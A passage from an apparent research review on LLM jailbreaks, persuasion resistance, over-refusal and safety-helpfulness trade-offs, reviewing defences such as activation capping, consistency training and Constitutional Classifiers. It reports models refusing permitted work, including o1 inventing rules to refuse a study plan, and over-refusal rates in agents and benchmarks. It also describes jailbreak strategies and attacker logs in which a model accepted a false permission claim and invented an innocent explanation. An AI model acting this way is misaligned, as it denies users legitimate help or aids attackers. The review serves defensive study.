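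Capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that capping might weaken the models' soft skills. Few other studies of safety measures check for that kind of loss, and this result is evidence that it doesn't always occur. But the researchers tried many settings and reported the best, and the emotional intelligence test has only 171 problems. They also found that requests for fiction in a particular voice cause drift, so capping may make models worse at writing fiction, which none of the four tests measures.

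The jailbreaks had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so reducing that rate by 60% would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The models are larger than those in the other studies but are not frontier models, and all answered without reasoning first.

### One mechanism or many

Persona jailbreaks, gibberish strings and appeals to authority look very different, but if they act on the model in the same way, a single defence might stop them all. Two studies of whether they do reached nearly opposite conclusions.

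Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they averaged the difference in activations between the request with the jailbreak and the plain request. They then subtracted this jailbreak vector from the model's activations as it answered other successful jailbreaks, including types not used to compute the vector. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, average success fell from 100% to below 14% with every vector, and often to zero. With random vectors of the same size, it fell only to between 57% and 71%. Even the vector from gibberish strings stopped jailbreaks written in plain English.

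The jailbreak vectors mostly pointed away from a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which suggests that jailbreaks make a request register as less harmful. When Ball and colleagues removed that direction from the vectors, the vectors became much less effective at preventing jailbreaks in six of the seven models. Average jailbreak success rose from 2% to 48% in Vicuna 13B but hardly changed in MPT 7B. The jailbreaks that reduced apparent harmfulness most also weren't the most successful ones. The researchers conclude that reducing apparent harmfulness is a central mechanism but not the only one.

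Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods. For five models, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods included in training, the best probes were at least 70% accurate for every model and over 80% accurate for three. When the researchers held one method out of training and tested on it, accuracy was usually under 70% and often worse than guessing. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features.

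Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks with plain requests, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Suppose every jailbreak makes a request look less harmful, but only some lower the apparent harm enough to get an answer, or meet whatever other conditions an answer requires. The drop in apparent harm would then dominate the jailbreak vectors, but it would do little to help a probe tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones, because both would contain it.

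Subtracting a jailbreak vector can also stop a jailbreak without reversing what the jailbreak did. Ball and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse even harmless questions. Since the jailbreak vectors point roughly the opposite way, subtracting one pushes the model towards refusing, whatever method the attacker used. Their results show that jailbreaks have to get past the same decision about whether to refuse, but not that they all do so in the same way. The theory of refusal-escape directions also allows for many different changes to a prompt that weaken the same refusal.

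The probes also have a weakness, because some jailbreak methods succeed far more often than others. A probe could do well in training by learning to recognise the method, then fail on methods it was not trained on. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not find. On present evidence, it seems most likely that different methods reach a shared final stage by several routes. Social cues could be one of those routes, but neither study isolated them.

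A developer could use either finding to defend a model. Kirch and colleagues used their best probe to adjust activations, which cut compliance with plain harmful requests from 21.0% to 4.8% on average while keeping MMLU scores roughly steady. But the probe was trained on all the attack methods, so its protection may not extend to new ones. Subtracting a jailbreak vector works on attacks it wasn't made from, but it can lower the model's general performance. It worked best on Qwen 1.5 14B, where almost every vector cut attack success to zero, but that model's MMLU score fell by 16 points.

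## Experiments that train the vulnerability away and measure the cost

According to the fourth step of the argument, developers who train a model to resist the persuasion used in jailbreaks will also weaken some habits that users rely on. A good assistant weighs expertise, keeps to what it agreed earlier, accepts valid corrections and adapts its tone. When a programmer points out that a function fails on an empty list, the model should check and fix it. Someone whose father has just died needs a different tone from someone who wants a recipe.

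In *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to imitate people more faithfully. They compiled 244 psychological patterns from about 12,000 papers, including conformity and obedience to authority, and had language models write 11,359 scenarios in which several patterns reinforce or oppose one another. A judge model scored a character's behaviour against a checklist for the scenario, from −100% to 100%. Training raised the score of Qwen3 8B, an open model, from 54.4% to 70.3%.

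The researchers describe a "fundamental tension" between this realism and safety. A model that portrays antisocial people convincingly may produce toxic text, and one that has learned how authority and reciprocity influence people could use them on its users. But the researchers didn't measure compliance with harmful requests before and after training, so this worry is reasonable but unproven. A model can write a gullible character without being gullible, as novelists do, and the tension can't be absolute, because Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose developers train them for safety, scored 85.1% and 79.5%.

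Wang and colleagues also found that this ability is easy to damage by accident. When they trained Qwen3 8B on general reasoning examples and ordinary role-play, without the psychological scenarios, its score fell to 31.3%. They suspect that such data strengthens the manner of a helpful assistant and weakens everything else. Because this drop occurred without any safety training, researchers who saw a similar one after safety training would need a control before attributing it to that training.

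### Training models to resist and to accept persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested the fourth step most directly in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They argued that a model must resist bad arguments and accept good ones, and that training only one of these skills might harm the other.

They created the training data by having two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, debate trivia questions. At each turn, the persuading model wrote separate replies that appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, and the listening model wrote one receptive reply and one resistant one. The debate therefore branched into a tree, up to four turns deep. Each reply got a score:

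score = (1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies that directly follow it

Suppose one reply just says "I disagree" but leads to two correct answers, while another gives in and leads to none. The first scores 2 and the second 0, so preference training teaches the model to favour the first. The researchers trained three versions of each model, one on pairs where the preferred reply resists, one on pairs where it accepts, and one on an equal mixture.

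Half the test dialogues challenged a correct answer and half corrected a wrong one. The first figure in each table cell is how often the model kept a correct answer, and the second is how often it accepted a correction.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% / 65.6% | 27.1% / 59.2% | 54.5% / 61.5% |
| Accept only | 20.9% / 62.6% | 27.6% / 57.4% | 41.7% / 66.2% |
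| Resist only | 64.7% / 22.4% | 54.7% / 19.4% | 50.7% / 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% / 59.2% | 61.7% / 60.2% | 80.4% / 68.7% |

Resist-only training cut all three models' acceptance of valid corrections by 40 to 48 percentage points. The largest model didn't get better at keeping correct answers either, because some training runs taught it to refuse to answer. Balanced training improved both resistance and acceptance in the two Llama models. Mistral gained 28 points of resistance and lost about six points of acceptance, roughly the variation between runs. Average accuracy across the three models rose from 48.9% to 63.9%.

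A test of resistance alone would have missed most of the damage from resist-only training. When a user asked the untrained 70B model "Are you sure?", its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only model lost 0.4 points, but its accuracy was only 43.9% before the challenge. The balanced model scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it. On a separate test of misinformation, the untrained model adopted false claims 60.8% of the time, the resist-only model 15.1% and the balanced model 22.7%, so balanced training may have reduced resistance slightly there compared with resist-only training.

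Balanced training of the 70B model also improved the accuracy it reached in debates with an 8B model. Without the training, the pair's accuracy varied by 8.7 points depending on which model spoke first, because the weaker model often persuaded the stronger one to abandon a correct answer. Training the larger model mostly removed this gap and raised the pair's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. On commonsense questions, which were not in the training data, the gap shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8.

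Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked for what makes the balanced 8B model change its answer. They could predict its choice with 96% accuracy from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference, so the model apparently learned to judge claims by their content.

That is evidence against the strong form of the fourth step, at least for facts. On a trivia question, the model can check a claim against its own knowledge. When a user says she is a nurse, the model has no stored answer to compare with, and a false claim may be exactly as plausible as a true one, so telling good persuasion from bad is probably harder.

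Later work on sycophancy has used larger models but tested only whether they resist a user's wrong suggestions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had each model answer a question without any hint, then trained it to give the same answer when the user preferred a wrong option. Gemma 2 27B's rate of avoiding the user's wrong answer rose from 70.4% to 80.0%, and its score on the MMLU exam rose from 76.9% to 78.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's avoidance rate rose from 86.0% to 89.2%, but its MMLU score fell by about a point. Because the user in these tests never suggests the right answer, a model that had learned to ignore users altogether would pass, and the results of resist-only training show that this is a real danger.

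### Measuring over-refusal

When a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, the usual sign of overcorrection is that it also refuses harmless ones. XSTest, the best-known test for this, pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe counterparts (*CourtGuard*, 2026). One such safe prompt is a programmer's question about killing a process. OR-Bench is a larger collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and researchers often use its hard subset of 1,319 prompts.

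Scoring these tests requires a different tool from scoring jailbreaks, because a classifier trained to spot harmful text will correctly label a needless refusal as safe and so miss the problem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026). Many researchers search for stock refusal phrases instead, but this can overcount or undercount refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusals at 32.8% when judge models put them at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers. Claude Opus 5 declines more conversationally, and phrase matching found only 7.0% where the judges found 11.5%.

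The table gives Jordan's refusal rates for six commercial models in August 2026. The first three tests contain harmless prompts, and HarmBench contains harmful ones. The last column, the gap in percentage points between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, is calculated from the others.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% | 70.7 |
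| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% | 75.2 |

The refusal figures for Claude Opus 5 include prompts blocked by a separate classifier, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. The figures for other models leave out blocked prompts, which were rarer. Among those models, GPT-5.6 sol had the most blocks, 146 among the 7,664 prompts in Jordan's whole collection, so its HarmBench refusal rate is somewhat too low.

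XSTest has become too easy to reveal differences between these models. On the harder tests, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This may reflect a trade-off, or the models may just have similar judgement and developers who chose different levels of caution.

*RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biology prompts, tries to separate judgement from caution with a score:

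J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses 60% of both kinds of request scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. The gap column applies the same idea to the general tests. Gemini 3 Flash refuses relatively little, but by that measure it distinguishes the two kinds of request better than Claude Haiku 4.5, which refuses the most. However, *RefusalBench* counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though a biologist might have a legitimate reason to ask.

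Over-refusal can also affect agents, which act on a user's behalf. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models had to decide whether to proceed with a task or hold back. They held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. About half of the scenarios were built to provoke needless caution, so the first rate would probably be lower in ordinary work.

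### What one percentage point costs

Small changes in over-refusal matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. If a new safety measure raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by one percentage point, the model refuses 9,999 more of them, or about 100 for each harmful request.

The cost per harmful request actually stopped is higher, since the old model already refused some of them. It is

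harmless requests refused per extra harmful one stopped = (1 − b)·Δf / (b·Δr)

where b is the share of requests that are harmful, Δf is the increase in refusals of harmless requests, and Δr is the increase in refusals of harmful ones. If the measure raises refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 99%, it stops nine more in a million, at a cost of about 1,100 refused users each.

A rise in refusals on XSTest overstates the rise in ordinary traffic, however, because all its prompts look suspicious. If only 1% of harmless requests look like that, a ten-point rise on XSTest raises the overall refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.1 points, or about ten refused users for each harmful request received. Whether that is worth it depends on the harm. Most people would accept thousands of mistaken refusals to withhold a working weapon design, but far fewer refusals to withhold a rude joke.

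### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this in reasoning models. They started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training Qwen 32B to reason. They trained it for five passes on 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, which pairs short, fixed reasoning with a refusal, or SafeChain, which contains long reasoning.

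| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Learning to reason made the model far more willing to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal reversed this almost completely but left the model worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason. SafeChain improved safety less and lowered accuracy by seven points.

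Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this sequence of training stages. A simpler explanation for much of the loss is that 1,000 examples of brief, identical reasoning taught the model to end its reasoning early. Training on harmless questions with equally brief reasoning would test this, but they didn't try it.

Results from two other reasoning models give more reason for doubt. Training on the SafeChain examples lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a DeepSeek model, the same examples lowered accuracy by only one point and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suspect that accuracy fell so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they resembled the model's style.

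Definitions of the safety tax differ on whether it has to exist. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and reports that known remedies still leave a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as whatever reasoning performance a model loses, so the tax can be zero. The second definition is more useful because it lets experiments settle whether the loss is avoidable. The SAVeR² training method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then uses reinforcement learning on examples of moderate difficulty. Other remedies described in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) include freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. If such changes reduce the loss, at least part of it came from the training method.

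### A costly method or a limit on every method

Imagine plotting every model that anyone could build, with safety on one axis and usefulness on the other. The best models form a frontier:

F(s) = the greatest usefulness that any method can achieve at safety level s

A fixed trade-off means that F falls as s rises. A training run that gains safety and loses usefulness doesn't prove this, since the model may have ended up well below the frontier. The summarizer that Zeng and colleagues used against persuasion, for example, made GPT-4's answers worse by removing detail. LIMO-32B after SafeChain was below the frontier, because the model it started from was more accurate and about as safe.

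If a training run makes a model both safer and more useful, the starting model had not reached the best possible trade-off between the two. Such a run shows that safety can sometimes improve without making a model less useful, but not whether the last few jailbreaks can be removed that way. Training runs alone can't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, because a later method might avoid it. Proving that requires a mathematical argument, and the existing ones depend on assumptions that may not hold for real models.

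### Teaching a model the policy

Deliberative alignment is one of the methods that seem to have improved both. According to *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gives the model sensitive requests with the relevant safety policy and records its reasoning and answers. It removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall and apply the policy. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that can read the policy.

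In its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) compared o1, trained this way, with the older GPT-4o. On a difficult set of harmful requests, 92% of o1's answers were safe, compared with 71.3% of GPT-4o's. o1 also answered 94% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 92.4% for GPT-4o. On requests that combined text and images, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, but its share of safe answers was lower, at 96% compared with 99%.

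These are large gains without a matching loss, but o1 was also a more capable model with a different kind of training, so we can't attribute the gains to deliberative alignment alone. Reasoning about policy also introduced a new kind of error. In about 0.09% of roughly 100,000 test conversations, o1 invented a rule and withheld information because of it. One user asked for a study plan to support a university application, and o1 refused because it decided that writing one would be cheating. XSTest would be unlikely to catch such a case, because it uses harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and this request had none.

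Smaller models have done much worse with similar training. *STAR-1* (2025) presents its method as a practical version of deliberative alignment that uses only about 1,000 examples. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested STAR-1 and another method, SafePATH, on a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and to 41.2% with SafePATH. Both trained models refused every harmful request that appeared openly. When they had to piece the request together from fragments, 45% of the STAR-1 model's responses were still unsafe, as were 18% of the SafePATH model's. Such training could therefore make a model refuse many more harmless requests and still leave it easy to jailbreak.

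Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that the choice of teacher also affects how much performance a model loses. They had seven reasoning models write safety examples for six models without reasoning training. When the weakest teacher taught the largest student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student's general performance fell by 48% to 57%. A stronger teacher caused a much smaller drop, which again suggests that the loss depends on the training method.

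They also found that when the safety-trained student gave unsafe answers, its internal activity tended to resemble that of the student before safety training. They therefore generated eight answers and chose the one whose activity least resembled the earlier student's. This reduced successful attacks by a relative 28% to 35% on three tests. The researchers call the loss of usefulness minimal, but they report losses of 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on MMLU. The lingering resemblance is what we would expect from the argument's second step, but the earlier student was already instruction-trained, so the resemblance doesn't have to come from pretraining.

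### Safe completions

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) changed what OpenAI rewards in training. Earlier training taught models to decide whether to comply or refuse based on the request, so its wording mattered a lot. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks when it was phrased as an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly.

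Safe-completion training grades the answer instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A full answer that is perfectly helpful but severely unsafe earns 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Multiplying the scores therefore rewards the model for helping as far as it safely can.

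The researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one with each approach, and had people compare their answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests related to illegal behaviour. Reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, beat o3 by similar margins, with 90% of its answers rated safe against 85%. Its unsafe answers were also less serious. On biological risks, 14.7% of them could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

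Because it compares a matched pair of models, this is the best evidence here against a fixed trade-off in a model close to a commercial product. But the gain in helpfulness depends partly on how helpfulness was defined. OpenAI's automatic grader gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and gives credit for warnings and alternatives, so a refusal that includes them counts as more helpful. That probably explains why the largest gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious requests. In the matched models, the researchers also saw a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illegal activity.

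GPT-5 declined to give specifications in response to the fireworks question and suggested official standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional. A dishonest user gets less from that answer than from o3's, but so does a licensed professional. When a model's answer depends less on who is asking, users gain less by claiming expertise, even if the claim is true. Average ratings can improve while the people with the best reasons to ask get worse answers.

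*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. It leaves the model refusing the same requests and changes only what the model writes when it refuses, so that the user gets an explanation and some alternatives. That could make refusals less frustrating, but a user whom the model wrongly refuses still doesn't get the answer.

### Training a model to ignore the disguise

Irpan and colleagues applied consistency training to jailbreaks as well as sycophancy. They disguised harmful requests using techniques such as role-play and kept the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. One method trains the model to answer the disguised request with its original refusal. The other trains the model's internal activations, rather than its output, to match on the two prompts just before it replies.

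The table shows results for two models. ClearHarm measures successful jailbreaks, so lower is better. The other columns show how often each model answered harmless prompts.

| Model and training | ClearHarm | XSTest | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extra training | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Matching words | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matching activations | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
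| Gemma 2 27B, no extra training | 71.3% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| Matching words | 3.5% | 72.1% | 90.5% |
| Matching activations | 13.5% | 75.6% | 95.2% |

On Gemini, matching words nearly eliminated the jailbreaks but made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. On Gemma, the same method was almost as effective, with a loss of two or three points on harmless prompts, and matching activations removed most of the jailbreaks with no measurable loss. The same safety gain can evidently come with very different losses in different models. The tests used only 86 harmless prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, so differences of a few points mean little, but Gemini's 25-point loss is too large to dismiss.

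Part of that loss came from how the researchers chose among training runs. Milder settings preserved more helpfulness but less safety. The training data was also one-sided, because every example ended in a refusal. The same imbalance made Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' resist-only models stubborn. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts with proper answers, as developers normally do, would fix the over-refusals, but they left these out to compare the methods in isolation.

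Consistency training assumes that the text added to a request is irrelevant. That is right when the text is a role-play and the request is for a nerve agent, but if the text says that the user is a nurse, or that she is frightened and alone, the answer often should change. Someone has to decide which cues the model will learn to ignore, and more data can't settle that. Neither XSTest nor WildJailbreak would reveal a bad choice, because the researchers scored only whether the model answered, not how well.

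## Evidence from deployed systems

In almost all experiments so far, researchers wrote or chose the prompts. Attackers use whatever works, so records of what they type can show whether they rely on social cues, technical tricks or neither.

### What attackers typed

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected from attackers' own machines. The attackers had used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, mostly to write and run software. The logs contained no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model went ahead.

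In one log, such a claim reversed a model's answer. An operator wanted to email tens of millions of people in the name of an old social site. The model objected that many of them had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed the addresses belonged to former users. The model accepted this, concluded that "the ethical question evaporates", and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. In other logs, a remark such as "it's my own site" came shortly before password attacks.

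A claim of permission looks like an appeal to authority, but permission changes what a model should do, because companies hire people to attack their systems. Marie Curie's presence in a laboratory prompt doesn't make a drug recipe safer to hand out. A model that believes a false claim of permission may therefore be failing to check a fact rather than deferring to someone. The logs also have no neutral prompts for comparison, and the models might have done much of the work without the claim, since tasks such as setting up a mail server are ordinary.

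The models sometimes refused. One operator got help with password attacks in some sessions, but in others the model declined to build a form for stealing passwords and asked for written authorization before running an exploit. Another attacker gave up on a model that kept objecting and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work without a jailbreak.

The most capable operation that Biasini describes didn't use social cues either. Its operators divided each attack among more than a dozen specialised agents so that no single request looked like an attack, and the researchers found almost no sign of refusals. This fits the argument about social patterns less well than the idea that safety training covers too few situations.

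Biasini gives neither the number of logs nor a success rate, and the sample is not random. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers exposed the logs by accident, so careless people are probably overrepresented. Attackers who run models on their own hardware or delete their logs are likely to be missing. Someone who gave up after one refusal would also leave little worth describing.

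Developers see a different sample, the misuse they catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and selected because they were notable rather than typical. Only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Those models' safeguards may have deterred attackers, but the public had access to Fable for only about two months of that period.

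### Jailbreaks that people share

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreaks from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. Removing near-duplicates left 198 prompts. They rewrote each one in 71 ways, sent the rewritten prompts to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and counted 2.0% of the replies as clear successes. The table shows the most successful strategy in each of their eight categories.

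| Category | Most successful strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Emotional manipulation | 4.9% |
| Linguistic | Padding with harmless text | 4.4% |
| Academic | Theoretical discussion | 3.7% |
| Structural | Role-play | 3.5% |
| Social engineering | Claim of expertise | 3.4% |
| Technical | Base64 encoding | 2.7% |
| Advanced | Jailbreak prefix | 2.6% |
| Encoding | ROT13 letter substitution | 1.2% |

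The researchers conclude that psychological manipulation is the dominant threat. Emotional appeals clearly beat Base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and symbols. But padding, which has no social content, came within half a percentage point of emotional appeals and beat claims of expertise. With fewer than 3,000 tests per strategy, that gap could be due to chance. The 4.9% and 2.7% are also the best results in their categories, so they don't show that psychological strategies in general worked nearly twice as well as technical ones.

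The difference also depended on the developer. Prompts from Discord, where psychological attacks were the most common type, succeeded 3.9% of the time against Claude models, while the mostly technical prompts from GitHub succeeded 0.9% of the time. Against OpenAI's models, the rates were 1.6% and 1.8%. If greater vulnerability to social attacks came directly from human text, both companies' models should show it, unless their corpora differ greatly.

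Two features of the study make its figures less certain. The researchers classed 44.9% of replies as neutral, meaning partial or ambiguous, over 20 times as many as they classed as clear successes. Grading those replies more strictly or loosely could reorder the table. They also report 199,368 tests, many more than 198 prompts require, and attribute the excess to retries. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and they had 312 prompts before removing duplicates. They may have tested the duplicates too, which would give popular jailbreaks extra weight.

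Gasmi and colleagues did the rewriting themselves, so the success rates measure what worked on these models, not what attackers prefer. The prompts came from public, English-language forums, and people with better methods have reason to keep them private. Developers can also read these forums, so they may already have trained their models against the best-known tricks. The search relied on words associated with jailbreaks, so it would have missed plain claims such as "it's my own site", which people also have no need to share.

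### Differences between vendors

All the large developers pretrain on vast amounts of human writing, so big differences between their finished models suggest how much later training can change. Working with FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) told models to persuade someone of a harmful view, such as support for terrorism, and counted how often the models tried. They found some very big differences between models, reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*.

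In an earlier round in August 2025, models that refused almost every direct request for help with a crime often agreed, without any jailbreak or social cue, to persuade another person to commit it. Safety training had apparently taught them to refuse the first kind of request but not the second, closely related kind.

By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases on the most harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried in almost all of them, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers deleted two lines from the prompt, one about research and another urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time. Its rate was about 90% with the low reasoning setting and 25% with the high one. The other two models stayed near zero at both settings.

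The rates also varied widely between successive releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which probably shared most of their pretraining. This variation is better evidence for the influence of post-training than the comparison between companies, whose corpora and safeguards differ in unknown ways. Kowal and colleagues conclude that developers can cut compliance with these requests to near zero, but only with deliberate effort.

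However, the test measures whether a model will try to persuade others, not whether the model is easy to persuade. A model could refuse every request for terrorist propaganda and still give in when a user tells a story about their sister. FAR.AI had published the test in 2025, so developers could have trained their models to do well on it. Low rates of attempted persuasion on extreme topics also don't show whether a model has become less willing to write a charity appeal.

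Vendor rankings also change from test to test. Claude models did worse than OpenAI's on the forum jailbreaks, but both did well here. In Jordan's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more of the harmful prompts than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol did.

### Screening the conversation instead

A developer can also leave the main model's habits alone, such as believing a user who claims to be a nurse or keeping its promises, and use a second system to screen the conversation. Anthropic's version, called Constitutional Classifiers, uses smaller models trained to block harmful content. The developer generates their training examples from a constitution, a written set of rules about which content to block. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the main model writes it and stops the reply if it becomes harmful.

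In February 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of advanced jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Anthropic later said that they also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, though the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. Outsiders whom the company paid to attack the system found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on many different questions.

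Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system much cheaper. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, since some harmful replies look innocent alone. To save computation, they then had a small classifier check everything and send only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a probe on the main model's activations. Since the main model computes these anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then calculates

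final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
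|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Combined classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and well established. If the first system in the table uses about as much computation as the one Anthropic announced in 2025, the last system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

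The gain in protection is less certain, because attackers found only one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the first system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attackers also faced different questions and rewards in different rounds. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

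Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%. But their retrained version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design. The final rate is low, with at most 500 harmless requests refused in every million.

The second classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that complied far more often when "your sister" asked about a steroid. A model pretrained on human conversation can evidently be part of a system that is very hard to jailbreak, at least when the model only labels conversations. This is evidence against the strongest form of the fourth step, which predicts a loss of useful behaviour whatever method the developer uses. But these classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the subject alone is often enough to identify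 a harmful request. A classifier for bulk email would need information about whether the recipients had signed up, which the conversation doesn't reveal.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) called the order the US government's most significant intervention yet in an AI company's operations.

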